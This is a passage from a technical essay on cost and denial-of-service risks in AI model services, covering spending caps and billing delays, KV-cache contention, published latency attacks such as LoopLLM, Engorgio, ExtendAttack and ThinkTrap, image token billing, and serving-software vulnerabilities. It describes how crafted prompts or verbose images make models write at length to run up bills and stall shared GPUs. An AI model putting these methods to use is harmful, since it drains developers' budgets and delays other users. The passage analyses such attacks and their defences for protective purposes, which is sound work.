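Google recommends automatic top-ups to avoid interruptions, but lets developers limit how much these can charge each month. Once the top-ups reach that limit, the balance can run out as before, and the developer has to decide whether to buy more.

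### Late billing data

A spending cap can act only on charges that the provider has already recorded. The developer usually pays for whatever the model generates in the meantime, which is roughly

overshoot = spending per minute × delay in minutes

In the earlier example, the attacker spends 90 cents a minute with an output cap of 1,000 tokens, and up to $58.50 a minute with a cap of 65,000. Google's project caps for Gemini have a delay of about ten minutes, and Stephen and Babar (2026) state in *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs* that customers pay for any excess during that time. The delay would cost the developer $9 in the first case and up to $585 in the second. Google's limit on spending per ten minutes, where it applies, would hold the excess on the lowest paid tier to about $10.

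Such rates have been reported in practice. PPC Land's *Google finally adds Gemini API spend caps after billing chaos hit devs* mentions a developer whose charges reportedly grew by $200 in 20 minutes, even after the developer deleted every API key (a credential that lets software use the account). At that rate, a ten-minute delay costs another $100.

The delay is far longer at AWS, which updates its budget data up to three times a day, typically 8 to 12 hours apart. Twelve hours of the example attack would cost $648 with the lower output cap. With the higher one, the theoretical maximum is about $42,000, which makes the spending cap nearly useless against a fast attack.

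Google has also introduced caps in its general cloud billing system that use quick estimates based on list prices instead of waiting for final charges. Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* still advises customers to set the cap slightly below the amount they can afford. Requests in progress when the cap is reached run to completion, and the customer pays for them. If 100 answers were in progress and each grew to an output limit of 65,000 tokens, they could add nearly $98 at $15 per million tokens.

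Paying in advance does not entirely avoid the problem. Google acknowledges that a balance can fall below zero before the system stops the service, and it deducts the shortfall from the customer's next purchase. In *How to set organization usage limits?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a participant warned that a balance there could stay negative for hours before the cutoff. This is one user's account from before OpenAI introduced its current spending limits.

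Caps can also block customers who haven't reached them. In *Tier 2 upgrade not propagating to API backend* (2026), a Gemini customer reported that requests had failed for more than eight days with a message about exceeding the monthly cap, although the customer had spent about $250 and was entitled to spend $2,000. No attacker was involved, but the application was as unavailable as it would have been during a denial-of-service attack.

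### What providers offer in late 2026

OpenAI's policy on hard caps has changed twice. In April 2024, OpenAI introduced monthly project limits that rejected any requests beyond them. In his blog post *OpenAI*, Willison welcomed the limits because they let him publish an experimental demonstration without risking "accidental bankruptcy". OpenAI later turned the limits into alerts, explaining that requests would "continue to be processed without interruption", as quoted in the forum thread *How to Set Billing Limits and Restrict Model Usage for a Project*. A participant in *Project limits not being respected* guessed that late usage data had been one reason for the change. Hard limits returned on July 22, 2026, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*.

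The three companies that sell access to their own models now offer hard caps, and also set monthly ceilings of their own:

| Service | Ceiling set by the provider | Cap that the developer can set |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | $500, $5,000 or $200,000 on the paid tiers | An organization or a project |
| Anthropic API | $500, $1,000 or $200,000 on the standard tiers | An organization, or any workspace except the default one |
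| Google Gemini API | $250, $2,000, or from $20,000 to over $100,000 | A project |

These ceilings protect the provider from customers who cannot pay and protect customers from their own overspending. But a $200,000 ceiling does little to protect a developer who normally spends $600 a month.

Rate limits also don't spread the allowance over the month. On its lowest paid tier, OpenAI allows a million tokens a minute for GPT-6 Astra. If every request sets an output cap and nearly all those tokens are output, they cost about $50 a minute, and the $500 monthly allowance would last about ten minutes. On the highest tier, the limit is 40 million tokens a minute, and the $200,000 allowance would last about 100 minutes. Anthropic's lowest standard tier allows $4 worth of Sonnet 5.5 output a minute, which would use up $500 in just over two hours.

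The ceiling can also rise during an attack. OpenAI automatically moves customers to the middle tier once they have bought $100 of credit in total, and to the highest tier once they have bought $500. An account with automatic top-ups of $100 could therefore reach the highest tier after five purchases and have a monthly ceiling of $200,000, even if an attacker had caused all the spending. Google also requires a wait after the first successful payment, of three days for the middle tier and 30 days for the highest, which gives a new customer more time to notice a problem before the ceiling rises.

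Customers who buy models through a general cloud company may have to build a spending cutoff themselves. AWS re:Post's *Governing Amazon Bedrock Costs* explains how to build one for Bedrock. When spending reaches the budget, an alert starts a small program that withdraws a team's permission to use the models. According to the article, the program will run late because the budget data arrive late. In May 2026, Microsoft offered no hard spending limit for OpenAI's models on Azure, but customers could set alerts and, with some programming, use them to trigger a cutoff.

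### Usage limits on subscriptions

On flat subscriptions, usage limits mainly protect the provider. In July 2025, Anthropic announced weekly limits for Claude subscribers, starting in late August. It said some customers were running its programming tool, Claude Code, around the clock, and others were sharing accounts or reselling access. It expected the limits to affect fewer than 5% of subscribers. Heavy use by paying customers was enough to prompt the change, without any attack on the service.

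In 2026, pressure for limits also came from companies that pay for their employees' use. The Miami Herald reported that OpenAI had begun to let administrators of ChatGPT Enterprise, its plan for large organizations, set credit limits for a whole workspace, teams and individual employees. The newspaper linked the change to a series of overspent corporate budgets, including Uber's 2026 budget for AI programming tools, which had run out by April.

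Individual limits stop one employee from using up everybody's credits, whether through heavy use, a faulty agent or a verbose image on a web page. An employee who reaches the limit can ask for more credits and explain what the task requires. But if an image caused the excess, the employee may not know that, and the administrator must choose between paying for further excess use and interrupting the work.

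## When one user's long answers slow everyone else

Rate limits and spending caps apply to one account at a time. An account that stays within them can still slow other customers' requests, because its long answers run on shared GPUs. The size of the slowdown depends on how the serving software groups requests and, above all, on how much memory is free.

### How requests share a GPU

Serving software batches requests so that each time the GPU fetches the model's weights, it generates a token for every request in the batch.

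The simplest method, static batching, fixes the requests in a batch at the start and admits no new ones until all of them have finished. Suppose a batch has 16 slots and each pass takes 35 milliseconds. Fifteen requests need 100 tokens each and one needs 4,000. The GPU completes the short answers in 3.5 seconds, but their slots stay empty and new requests have to wait until the long answer ends, after 140 seconds.

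Continuous batching removes most of that wait. After each decoding step, the software removes finished requests and fills the free slots from the queue. In the example, the long answer still holds one slot for 140 seconds, but about 600 short answers can pass through the other 15 in that time. *Fairness in Serving Large Language Models* (Sheng, Cao and colleagues, 2024) describes continuous batching and calls it the most widely used approach. *BlockJack* (2026), a study of a different attack on the KV cache, treats continuous batching with first-come-first-served admission as the default.

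Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service*, derive a limit on the delay that remains. When one long request joins a batch with *B* slots, other users wait longer for their first token by, on average, at most

prefill time of the long request ÷ *B*

This formula does not depend on the length of the long answer. The request can delay others while the GPU processes its input, but after that it only occupies its slot, and the other *B* − 1 slots keep taking new requests. With 16 slots and a 100-millisecond prefill, the limit is about 6 milliseconds, whether the answer is 100 tokens long or 10,000.

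The limit holds only while memory is free and the other requests fit into the remaining slots. A steady stream of long requests can break the second condition. The average number of slots they hold is their arrival rate multiplied by the time each one lasts. If six arrive per minute and each lasts 140 seconds, they hold an average of 14 of the 16 slots, and longer answers would leave even fewer for other users. A provider can raise the number of slots in software, but only as far as the GPU's memory allows.

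Even with free slots and memory, other users' answers arrive a little more slowly. All requests in a batch advance together, and on each pass the GPU reads the cached tokens of every one of them. Wang and colleagues approximate the time for one pass as

*c* × *F* ÷ *W* + *b*

where *c* is the cache size per token in bytes, *F* the number of cached tokens in all running requests, *W* the rate at which the GPU reads memory, and *b* the time for work that does not depend on the cache. Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, needs 144 KiB of cache per token, and Nvidia's L40S server GPU can read 864 GB per second. Fifteen answers of 2,000 tokens each would therefore add about 5 milliseconds to every pass. *Efficiency and Cost Alignment in Batched LLM Serving via Resource-Fair Scheduling* (2026) calls this a "batching externality", because long requests impose a cost on the short ones beside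 them.

Wang and colleagues measured an increase of that size. They ran Qwen3-8B in vLLM on one L40S with a batch size of 16, and made some of the requests hostile using LoopLLM, an attack that makes a model repeat itself. When 50 to 75% of requests were hostile, normal users' time to first token rose by only about 3 to 5.7%. Their time per output token rose by 5 milliseconds, or about 7%, so a 300-token answer would take 1.5 seconds longer, which is a nuisance at most.

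### When the memory fills

The paper's main experiment was less reassuring. Wang and colleagues ran three models, each on a single GPU, with normal requests arriving at random times. They added three published attacks that lengthen answers regardless of the server's state: LoopLLM; Engorgio, which suppresses the end-of-sequence token; and ExtendAttack, which disguises characters as number codes that the model has to decode. The table shows the effect on normal users. An eviction occurs when the server removes a running request to free memory.

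| Model | Attack | Mean time to first token (s) | 99th percentile (s) | Time per output token (ms) | Evictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | 0.15 | 0.27 | 35 | 0 |
| | Engorgio | 0.12 | 0.24 | 48 | 0 |
| | LoopLLM | 1.80 | 58.05 | 114 | 1,104 |
| | ExtendAttack | 0.85 | 11.90 | 80 | 538 |
| Gemma3-12B | None | 0.13 | 0.21 | 68 | 0 |
| | Engorgio | 0.13 | 0.20 | 68 | 0 |
| | LoopLLM | 3.46 | 36.83 | 126 | 3,414 |
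| | ExtendAttack | 10.55 | 52.71 | 164 | 3,179 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | None | 0.08 | 0.14 | 38 | 0 |
| | Engorgio | 0.10 | 0.14 | 49 | 0 |
| | LoopLLM | 1.07 | 0.56 | 57 | 89 |
| | ExtendAttack | 13.29 | 220.58 | 189 | 773 |

On Qwen3-8B, LoopLLM raised the mean wait from 0.15 to 1.80 seconds. The delay was very uneven, and the slowest 1% of requests waited about 58 seconds or longer. The abstract calls attacks of this kind "largely ineffective" against modern serving systems, which is hard to reconcile with the results for two thirds of the attacks in the table.

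Evictions, shown in the last column, explain the difference. Engorgio caused none, and the mean wait stayed within 0.03 seconds of normal. In all six cases with evictions, the mean wait rose more than fivefold.

Evictions happen when running requests need more memory than is set aside for the KV cache. Once Qwen3-8B's weights are loaded, an L40S has room for roughly 170,000 cached tokens. Sixteen requests of 2,000 tokens each would fill less than a fifth of that, which probably explains why the small test went so well. Twenty-one answers of 8,000 tokens each would fill nearly all of the cache.

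The first effect of a full cache is a blocked queue. By default, vLLM admits requests in order of arrival. If the first in line needs more memory than is free, the scheduler (the part of the software that admits and evicts requests) stops without checking whether a smaller request further back would fit. This is called head-of-line blocking, and it makes every queued request wait for a running one to release memory, even if the GPU has spare computing power.

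Meanwhile, the running requests keep growing. When there is no room for the next token, vLLM evicts the request that it admitted most recently and puts it at the front of the queue. Rebuilding the evicted cache can take time proportional to the square of the text's length. The user sees the answer stop partway and resume later. Evicting the newest request also tends to interrupt normal users who have just started, while sparing an attacker's long answer that has been running for a while.

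Wang and colleagues then tried attacks aimed at the scheduler, which work by keeping the memory full. These attacks did far more damage. With ordinary-looking text prompts, they raised the mean wait to 11 seconds on Qwen3-8B and 98 seconds on Gemma3-12B, about 75 and 742 times the normal wait. But on the DeepSeek model the factor was 68, less than ExtendAttack achieved on its own. In their survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) quote a range of 20 to 280 times, taken from earlier figures for the same attack.

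All this happened on a server with vLLM's default settings. It admitted requests in order of arrival without skipping any, kept one pool of memory for all customers, and did not limit how much of it each customer could hold. An attacker facing account rate limits would need several accounts. Each attack in the main experiment used at most $1.18 worth of tokens at the prices Wang and colleagues assumed, but the target was a single GPU. The researchers did not attack any public service.

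The result varied greatly with the model and the software. Llama-3.1-8B kept its normal time to first token even under the scheduler attack. It was limited to 8,192 tokens of context in these tests and tended to end its answers early. LoopLLM caused 86 evictions on this model without lengthening the mean wait, but the time per output token rose from 32 to 58 milliseconds.

SGLang, another open-source serving program, fared worse than vLLM in several tests. It reserves space for up to 4,096 output tokens per request, so about 41 requests would use up a budget of 170,000 tokens even if most of the memory were still empty. Engorgio, which had been harmless to Gemma3-12B on vLLM, caused a mean wait of 201 seconds on SGLang. LoopLLM caused a wait of 267 seconds, longer than the scheduler attack's 212. A provider that uses continuous batching may still be vulnerable to long answers alone, depending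 on how its software budgets memory.

### The ThinkTrap crashes

In *ThinkTrap*, a paper for the 2026 NDSS security conference, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) report much worse damage from long answers alone. They searched for 20-token text prompts that make a model write at length, guided only by the length of each reply. A successful search, one that produced a reply of more than 4,000 tokens, took at most 100,000 tokens of queries and cost between a few cents and 44 cents in their examples. Prompts optimized for one model usually produced fewer than 800 tokens on unrelated models, so an attacker would normally have to repeat the search for each target.

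*ThinkTrap* reports in its abstract that the attack can cut a service's throughput to 1% of its original capacity and sometimes cause complete failure. In slides for the conference talk of the same name, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) add that users may wait up to 100 times as long for a first token. These figures come from stress tests on private machines. The researchers tested commercial services only for the length of their answers.

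One of these machines had four Nvidia RTX 2080 Ti cards, a consumer model from 2018. It ran an eight-billion-parameter DeepSeek model through Transformers, a general-purpose library, rather than a dedicated serving engine like vLLM. The researchers sent ten hostile prompts a minute and allowed up to 32,768 tokens per answer. Each prompt took about four minutes of computation, so requests arrived much faster than the machine could finish them. After 80 prompts, memory use on the busiest card had risen from under 4 GB to 8 GB, and many requests failed or timed out. The server partly recovered, then ran out of memory again.

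Li and colleagues also tested shorter output caps. A cap of 1,024 tokens made almost no difference, and the service still slowed markedly at 256. Only a cap of 128 kept it stable. They conclude that caps low enough to stop the attack would ruin the service for normal users.

The first ThinkTrap machine may have slowed down because it had very little capacity. Ten answers a minute of at most 256 tokens come to no more than 43 tokens per second. If that was enough to slow the machine, ten ordinary users a minute asking for answers of that length would have slowed it too. By comparison, one L40S generated roughly 230 tokens per second for 16 requests in Wang and colleagues' small test. The results from the first ThinkTrap machine are therefore weak evidence about a commercial service.

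The result from the second machine is harder to dismiss. This machine had eight Huawei Ascend 910B processors with 64 GB of memory each, and ran a 70-billion-parameter model with a serving program called MindIE, which handled requests in order of arrival. Ten hostile prompts a minute overwhelmed this service as well. Even with a filter that stopped repetitive answers, it collapsed after only several tens of prompts. A model of this design needs about 10 GiB of cache for an answer of 32,768 tokens. If the same output limit applied here, about 35 such answers would have filled the memory left after loading the model.

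It is unclear which test produced the 1% figure. The paper's introduction describes a server with 16 Ascend processors and mentions five hostile prompts a minute, while the evaluation describes eight processors and ten prompts a minute.

The results do not really conflict with those of Wang and colleagues, whose small test ran 16 requests at a time and left plenty of memory free. In the ThinkTrap tests, requests with very high output limits kept accumulating. When Wang and colleagues let the memory fill, they saw long delays too, although vLLM queued and evicted requests instead of crashing. They also measured how long normal users waited, whereas Li and colleagues report figures for the whole service, which do not show how much of the delay would have fallen on other customers.

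Gu and colleagues argue more generally that how much an attack lengthens an answer cannot by itself predict a service failure, because the outcome also depends on spare capacity, existing limits, whether a backlog builds up, and which resources customers share. On that view, the important difference between these experiments is how close each server was to running out of memory, and either paper's headline result is a poor guide to what would happen on a service with a different amount of spare memory.

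### Fair queuing

A first-come-first-served queue handles requests in order of arrival, regardless of how much of the server each customer is already using. Sheng and colleagues' Virtual Token Counter shares the server according to how much work it has already done for each customer.

The scheduler keeps a counter for every customer. When it admits a request, it adds to the counter based on the number of input tokens, and it adds more each time the model generates an output token. Output tokens normally carry more weight because they take more resources to produce. Whenever there is room in the batch, the scheduler admits the next request from the waiting customer with the lowest counter. This method does not require an advance estimate of how long an answer will be.

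If a customer returns after a quiet period, the scheduler raises their counter to the lowest value among the customers already waiting. Without this step, someone could stay idle for a day and then use their much lower counter to crowd out everyone else.

Sheng and colleagues prove that if two customers both have requests waiting throughout a period, the service they receive differs by at most

2 × max(*w*ₚ*L*, *w*_q*M*)

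where *w*ₚ and *w*_q are the weights for input and output tokens, *L* is the longest permitted input and *M* is the number of tokens that fit in the running batch. This gap does not grow with time or with the number of requests an attacker sends.

They also limit how long a customer with nothing queued or running can wait before the scheduler admits a request:

2 × (*n* − 1) × max(*w*ₚ*L*, *w*_q*M*) ÷ *a*

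Here *n* is the number of customers and *a* is the server's lowest working rate, in weighted tokens per second. Suppose a server has ten customers, room for 10,000 tokens, an output weight of 2 and a lowest rate of 2,000. If inputs are short, the limit on the wait is 180 seconds. Most waits would be far shorter, but a three-minute guarantee is of little use to someone using a chat application.

The guarantee is this loose because the scheduler never interrupts a running request. An attacker who arrives when the service is quiet can fill the memory. The next customer then has to wait for some of the attacker's answers to finish, however low the customer's own counter is.

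Fair queuing slows customers with large jobs when the service is busy, whether or not those jobs are hostile. A provider can adjust the weights to give customers who pay more a larger share. The system counts a developer as one customer unless the provider distinguishes between end users. If a hostile end user makes one application produce long answers, the developer's counter rises and the application's other end users wait longer, while other developers are largely protected. An attacker with several accounts gets a share for each.

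Counting tokens can also understate the burden of a long answer. *Equinox* (2025) argues that token counts are not a universal measure of fairness, and proposes separate counters for user experience and resource use. For example, one user might receive a single answer of 4,000 tokens while another receives 40 answers of 100 tokens, with every prompt 300 tokens long. With an output weight of 2, the Virtual Token Counter adds 8,300 to the first user's total and 20,000 to the second's, because it counts the prompt each time. Yet the long answer uses about 6.6 times as much cache memory as the 40 short ones combined, summed over the steps in which each answer holds memory. Sheng and colleagues' method accepts other formulas, so a provider could correct this by counting memory use directly.

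### Quotas, skipping and more GPUs

A memory quota addresses the problem that fair queuing leaves open. If no customer may fill the KV cache, no single account can block the queue, but the quota can leave capacity unused. With ten customers and 170,000 tokens of cache, an equal quota would be 17,000 tokens, enough for two answers of 8,000. A customer's third such answer would have to wait even if the other nine customers were idle. Sheng and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off between tighter fairness and full use of the hardware. The quota also has to cover all of a person's or company's accounts together, or an attacker can get around it by opening more.

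Skip-ahead admission lets a small request pass a large one that does not fit in memory. This removes much of the head-of-line blocking, and people with short questions benefit most. But someone who submits a long document may wait indefinitely, because small requests keep taking memory as it frees up. Wang and colleagues point out that attackers could send small requests to take up that memory. Skipping also does nothing for requests already running, whose tokens still arrive more slowly when the cache is full.

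The provider could also evict the request that uses the most memory, which would often be an attacker's rather than a newcomer's. But a legitimate user's request would be evicted too if it were several thousand tokens into a report, and the server would take longer to rebuild the cache.

Li and colleagues tested a scheduler that interrupts long answers. After a request generated a fixed number of tokens, for example 1,024, the scheduler paused it and moved it behind the other waiting requests. They describe this as following the Virtual Token Counter, though Sheng and colleagues' version does not interrupt requests. Li and colleagues' scheduler kept the eight-processor service working when a single user attacked it. But it also repeatedly interrupted legitimate long tasks, such as solving mathematical problems, and they took considerably longer. Li and colleagues also warn that several attackers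 sending long requests at once could still congest the queue.

These schemes all determine who waits when memory is short. Adding GPUs can prevent the shortage. The room for cached tokens grows faster than the number of GPUs, because GPUs that share one copy of a model store its weights only once. On eight L40S cards, Qwen3-8B would have room for about two million cached tokens, more than 12 times as many as on one card. When Wang and colleagues kept the strength of their scheduler attack constant, going from two GPUs to four greatly reduced normal users' waits, and eight GPUs neutralized the attack.

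A stronger attack might still have succeeded. The provider also pays for hardware that is idle much of the time, and may pass that cost on to all its customers. Spare capacity shrinks at busy hours, when normal requests fill part of the memory. Using request patterns recorded from real services, Wang and colleagues found that an attack at those hours could cost 40% less.

Output caps also limit how much memory one answer can use. Gu and colleagues point out that a provider can enforce such hard limits without identifying an attacker, but may refuse service to legitimate heavy users as a result. A moderate cap combined with fair queuing and a generous memory quota seems a reasonable compromise, since each covers a weakness of the others. Customers with unusually long jobs would be inconvenienced most, and the provider could offer them reserved capacity.

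### From text prompts to images

Both sets of experiments used text prompts, so applying their results to verbose images is an inference. The same mechanism should apply, because a generated token takes up the same amount of cache whether it was generated in response to an image or text. The image's visual tokens and encoding add to the load.

Most studies of verbose images have not measured how they affect other users. In *ChronoPatch*, Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026) altered small areas of pictures to lengthen models' answers. They timed open models with one request at a time on a dedicated GPU, and on commercial services they measured the delay to their own requests, so neither test shows whether other users had to wait.

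The closest evidence comes from Gu and colleagues' GateDrain, an attack on systems in which a small image classifier on a device passes uncertain cases to a larger one in the cloud. Slightly altered pictures raised the share sent to the cloud from 46.3% to 99.9%, more than doubling the demand on the larger model. In a case study with the cloud queue already near capacity, the 99th-percentile response time for normal users rose about tenfold. The classifiers wrote no text, so the study didn't test long answers, but it shows how altered pictures can delay other users once a shared queue is nearly full.

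An attacker would need to have many verbose-image requests running at once to fill a server's memory. Xing and colleagues capped most of their models at 1,024 output tokens. At that length, with 1,000 input tokens each, about 84 requests would fill the 170,000-token cache in the Qwen3-8B example, assuming a vision-language model with the same cache size per token. The number would be lower on a server already busy with normal requests, and much higher on one with more GPUs.

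## What an image costs before any text is written

A request with an image uses the provider's hardware before the model generates any text. An ordinary large photograph or a long video is enough to make this expensive, even if nobody has altered it.

### From file to visual tokens

The service first has to get the image. An application can put it in the request, upload it beforehand or send a web address for the server to fetch. All three methods use network capacity and main memory but no GPU time. OpenAI accepts up to 1,500 images and 512 MB in one request. Anthropic's *Vision* gives a limit of 10 MB per image on the Claude API, and maximum dimensions of 8,000 by 8,000 pixels.

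The CPU then decompresses the file. At three bytes per pixel, an 8,000 by 8,000 image takes up 192 MB of memory, even if the file was tiny. A limit on file size therefore doesn't limit memory use. Corgea's *vLLM* describes the same problem with audio. vLLM limited audio uploads to 25 MB but did not check their decoded size, and a 25 MB file expanded to about 14.9 GB.

Next, the CPU resizes the picture and cuts it into tiles. In *ModServe*, Qiu, Biswas and colleagues (2025) timed these steps for six open models on a server with eight Nvidia A100 GPUs and 96 processor cores. Preparing the image added very little to the time to first token, and even less with more cores. The test pictures were similar in size to those in Microsoft Azure traffic, where the median width and height were around 500 pixels. An 8,000-pixel picture would take much longer to prepare.

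The vision encoder is the first step that needs a GPU. It took up 79% of the time to first token in Llama 3.2 11B and 25% in InternVL-2.5 26B. Encoding a single image kept the GPU's arithmetic units almost fully busy, so encoding two images in a batch takes roughly twice as long as encoding one. Decoding benefits far more from batching.

The encoder does not use the KV cache. Visual tokens enter the cache only at prefill, and their number depends heavily on the model. LLaVA-OneVision 72B turned an 896 by 896 image into 7,290 visual tokens, while NVLM-D 72B produced only 1,280, although both use a version of Qwen2 72B as their language model. At 320 KiB per token, the figure for the similarly sized Llama model in the first section, the image would take up about 2.2 GiB of cache in LLaVA-OneVision and 400 MiB in NVLM-D. The LLaVA-OneVision figure is nearly twice the cache needed for a 4,000-token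 answer.

Llama 3.2 Vision avoids much of this work by processing visual tokens in only a few of its layers. Qiu and colleagues found that prefill in such models could be up to ten times faster than in similar-sized models that treat visual tokens like text. The faster models usually scored about 5 points lower on a leaderboard of vision tasks.

A video is a series of images, so it costs far more. Papaioannou and Doudali (2026), in *Rocks, Pebbles and Sand*, sent requests one at a time to several open models and found these typical ranges:

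| Input | Tokens in the KV cache | Time to first token |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 10 to 10,000 | 0.01 to 0.1 seconds |
| Image | 1,000 to 10,000 | Usually under 1 second |
| Video | 10,000 to 100,000, sometimes more | 1 to 10 seconds |

In the earlier L40S example, a 100,000-token video would take up more than half of the 170,000-token cache before the model had written anything.

### How providers bill for an image

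OpenAI divides the picture into patches of 32 by 32 pixels and multiplies their number by 1.2 for its current models:

billed tokens = ⌈width ÷ 32⌉ × ⌈height ÷ 32⌉ × 1.2

The brackets mean rounding up. OpenAI may shrink the picture before counting patches, depending on the detail setting. For GPT-6 Astra, "low" shrinks it to fit within 512 by 512 pixels, and "high" allows at most 2,500 patches. "Original" and the default, "auto", keep nearly every picture at full size. The API rejects a picture that still needs more than 30,000 patches.

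Anthropic counts one token for each patch of 28 by 28 pixels, with no multiplier. Its recent models shrink any image whose longer side exceeds 2,576 pixels or that would need more than 4,784 tokens. For older models, the limits are 1,568 pixels and 1,568 tokens.

Google's token count for an image does not depend on the image's dimensions. For Gemini 3 and 4, Google's *Media resolution* lists approximate counts of 280 tokens per image at the lowest setting, 1,120 by default and 2,240 at the highest.

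A 4K picture, 3,840 by 2,160 pixels, therefore costs very different numbers of tokens:

| Model and setting | Calculation | Billed tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, auto or original | 120 × 68 × 1.2 | 9,792 |
| GPT-6 Astra, high | At most 2,500 × 1.2 | At most 3,000 |
| GPT-6 Astra, low | 16 × 9 × 1.2 | 173 |
| Recent Claude models | 92 × 52, after shrinking | 4,784 |
| Older Claude models | 52 × 30, after shrinking | 1,560 |
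| Gemini 3 and 4, default | Set by resolution level | About 1,120 |

Gemini's default for video is 70 tokens per frame, plus 25 tokens per second of sound. According to Tech Dev Notes (2026), the standard processing mode samples one frame per second. A ten-minute video with sound comes to about 57,000 tokens, or 183,000 at the high setting.

Images can raise a bill about as much as long answers do. On Claude Opus 5.5, where input costs $4 per million tokens, a 4K picture costs 1.9 cents and a thousand tokens of output cost 2 cents. In the captioning example, a seller would need only a good camera to send the shop 4K photographs instead of 1,000-by-1,000-pixel ones. If the shop used this model and 5% of its 100,000 photographs arrived in 4K, the extra input would cost about $70, compared with $90 for making the same number of captions ten times as long.

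GPT-6 Astra's default setting allows more waste. A picture just under the rejection limit uses nearly 36,000 tokens, about 29 times as many as a 1,024 by 1,024 one. The larger picture costs about 14 cents at $4 per million tokens, the rate in the opening example of OpenAI's *Image input token and cost calculator*.

The developer can prevent most of this by choosing a lower detail setting or shrinking pictures before sending them. Shrinking a product photograph does little harm to its caption, but shrinking a scanned document may make small print unreadable.

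### Where the bill differs from the work

When a provider shrinks a picture, it charges for the smaller version, but its CPUs must first decompress the original. At high detail, GPT-5.6 Sol reduces a 6,000 by 6,000 pixel picture to 2,500 patches, so it is billed as 3,000 tokens, the same as a 1,600 by 1,600 picture. The larger picture has 14 times as many pixels to decompress. The provider pays for that extra work, though it costs little compared with GPU time.

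Token counts are also a poor measure of the vision encoder's computation. In Qiu and colleagues' tests, an 896 by 896 image became 7,290 tokens in LLaVA-OneVision 7B and 1,280 in InternVL-2.5 26B. But the median encoding time was ten times as long in InternVL, whose encoder has 6 billion parameters, compared with 400 million in LLaVA-OneVision's. A provider that billed only by visual tokens would charge less for the slower encoding unless InternVL's price per token were high enough to make up the difference.

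Some token counts are mainly a way of setting a price. OpenAI's older GPT-4o bills 85 tokens per image plus 170 per tile, while the smaller GPT-4o mini bills 2,833 plus 5,667 per tile. A picture of 1,800 by 2,400 pixels makes four tiles, so it is billed as 765 tokens on GPT-4o and 25,501 on GPT-4o mini. A participant in the forum thread *GPT-4o-mini Vision API* wrote that OpenAI had acknowledged that the higher count was intentional, and that it made an image cost the same on GPT-4o mini as on the original GPT-4o. Estimates of GPU load based on billed tokens would therefore be badly wrong for these models.

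### Text requests stuck behind images

An image or video can delay other users even if the answer is one word long. If encoding counts as part of prefill, the average delay from one 10-second video is at most about 0.6 seconds in a batch of 16, according to Wang and colleagues' formula. Several videos in a row could delay everyone by much more.

Papaioannou and Doudali tested a server with four Nvidia H100 GPUs, using requests that were 70% text, 20% image and 10% video. In vLLM's default queue, a short question can wait behind a video.

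The researchers' scheduler, RPS-Serve, estimates each request's prefill time and memory use, and uses these estimates to sort requests into light, medium and heavy groups. Light requests go first, but a request's priority rises the longer it waits, so heavy ones eventually run. Because the scheduler sorts by these estimates, it can put a very long text prompt in the heavy group and a short video in the medium one.

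With LLaVA-72B, a scheduler that favours light requests cut the wait for image requests by 3 to 10 seconds compared with vLLM's default, while video requests waited about 1.5 to 3 seconds longer. Text requests still waited 2 seconds on average. Their 99th percentile wait was 3.7 seconds, compared with 0.53 seconds when the server received only text and used vLLM's default scheduling. A difference in load may explain part of that gap.

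RPS-Serve can also delay answers that have already begun, because it can evict a heavy request to make room for a light one. The slowest answers then take noticeably longer to finish. A user who submits a legitimate long video may experience this delay much as they would an attack.

None of these tests involved an attacker, and normal traffic can be just as uneven. In a week of Azure traffic, Qiu and colleagues found sudden bursts of image work, caused partly by requests containing many images. Some services sent 16 times as many images per request as others. A forecasting method that works well for text was wrong by 79% on average, so a provider would struggle to tell a deliberate flood of images from a busy customer by volume alone.

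In production data from *ServeGen* (2025), half of the requests in an image workload spent 75% of their time to first token in the image stages, before prefill began. A request with a small image could also get stuck at the encoder behind one with many large images.

### Separate machines for encoding

Qiu and colleagues' system, ModServe, runs image preparation and encoding on one group of machines and the language model on another. Text-only requests go straight to the language model. The system can spread a request with many images over several encoders, because each image is encoded independently.

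This arrangement stops a queue at the encoders from blocking text requests. Some interference remains because the language model still processes visual tokens in prefill alongside other users' text. ModServe can give shorter requests priority at that stage.

On 128 GPUs running recorded Azure traffic, ModServe handled 3.3 to 5.5 times as many requests as the systems it was compared with. It also reduced serving costs by 25 to 41.3% while meeting its targets for the time to first token. Much of the saving comes from adding encoders without adding copies of the whole model. But the system adjusts the number of machines only every five minutes, so a burst of traffic could still leave users who send images waiting.

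The results were much worse on a small server. Papaioannou and Doudali built their own version of ModServe, because Microsoft had not released the code, and gave two GPUs to encoding and two to the language model. Between 60% and 80% of total GPU capacity was idle. With LLaVA-72B, whose encoder has little to do, the average time to first token was 28 seconds, compared with 3 seconds under RPS-Serve, which shared all four GPUs. Text requests don't use the encoder, but they still waited more than 25 seconds because they could run on only two GPUs instead of four.

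Separation did help InternVL-38B, which spends a lot of time on encoding, cutting its latency per token by up to 35% compared with ordinary vLLM. The two papers disagree mostly because of scale. A company with 128 GPUs can move them between stages as demand changes, while a fixed split of four GPUs wastes any capacity that one half doesn't need. Sun and colleagues, whose encoding GPU was mostly idle, also conclude that the benefit depends on the model, the workload and how the operator divides the GPUs.

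*SpaceServe* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) runs the encoder and the language model on different parts of the same GPU at the same time. Encoding needs a lot of arithmetic but little memory, and decoding needs the reverse, so each can use what the other leaves idle. This seems a better fit for a small operator than reserving whole GPUs, though it protects text users less completely.

### Bugs that stop the whole server

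The delays described so far come from software that works as intended. Serving software can also have bugs that let one image or video exhaust a server's memory or crash it. Developers have found and fixed several such bugs in open-source serving programs. The table lists three, with severity scores out of 10.

| Software and flaw | Where it occurs | Affected versions | Severity | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
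| Text Generation Inference, CVE-2026-0599 | Fetching | 3.3.6; one database lists all versions before 3.3.7 | 7.5, high | 3.3.7 |
| vLLM, CVE-2026-34755 | Decompressing | 0.7.0 up to, but not including, 0.19.0 | 6.5, medium | 0.19.0 |
| vLLM, CVE-2026-22773 | Encoding | 0.6.4 up to, but not including, 0.12.0 | 6.5, medium | 0.12.0 |

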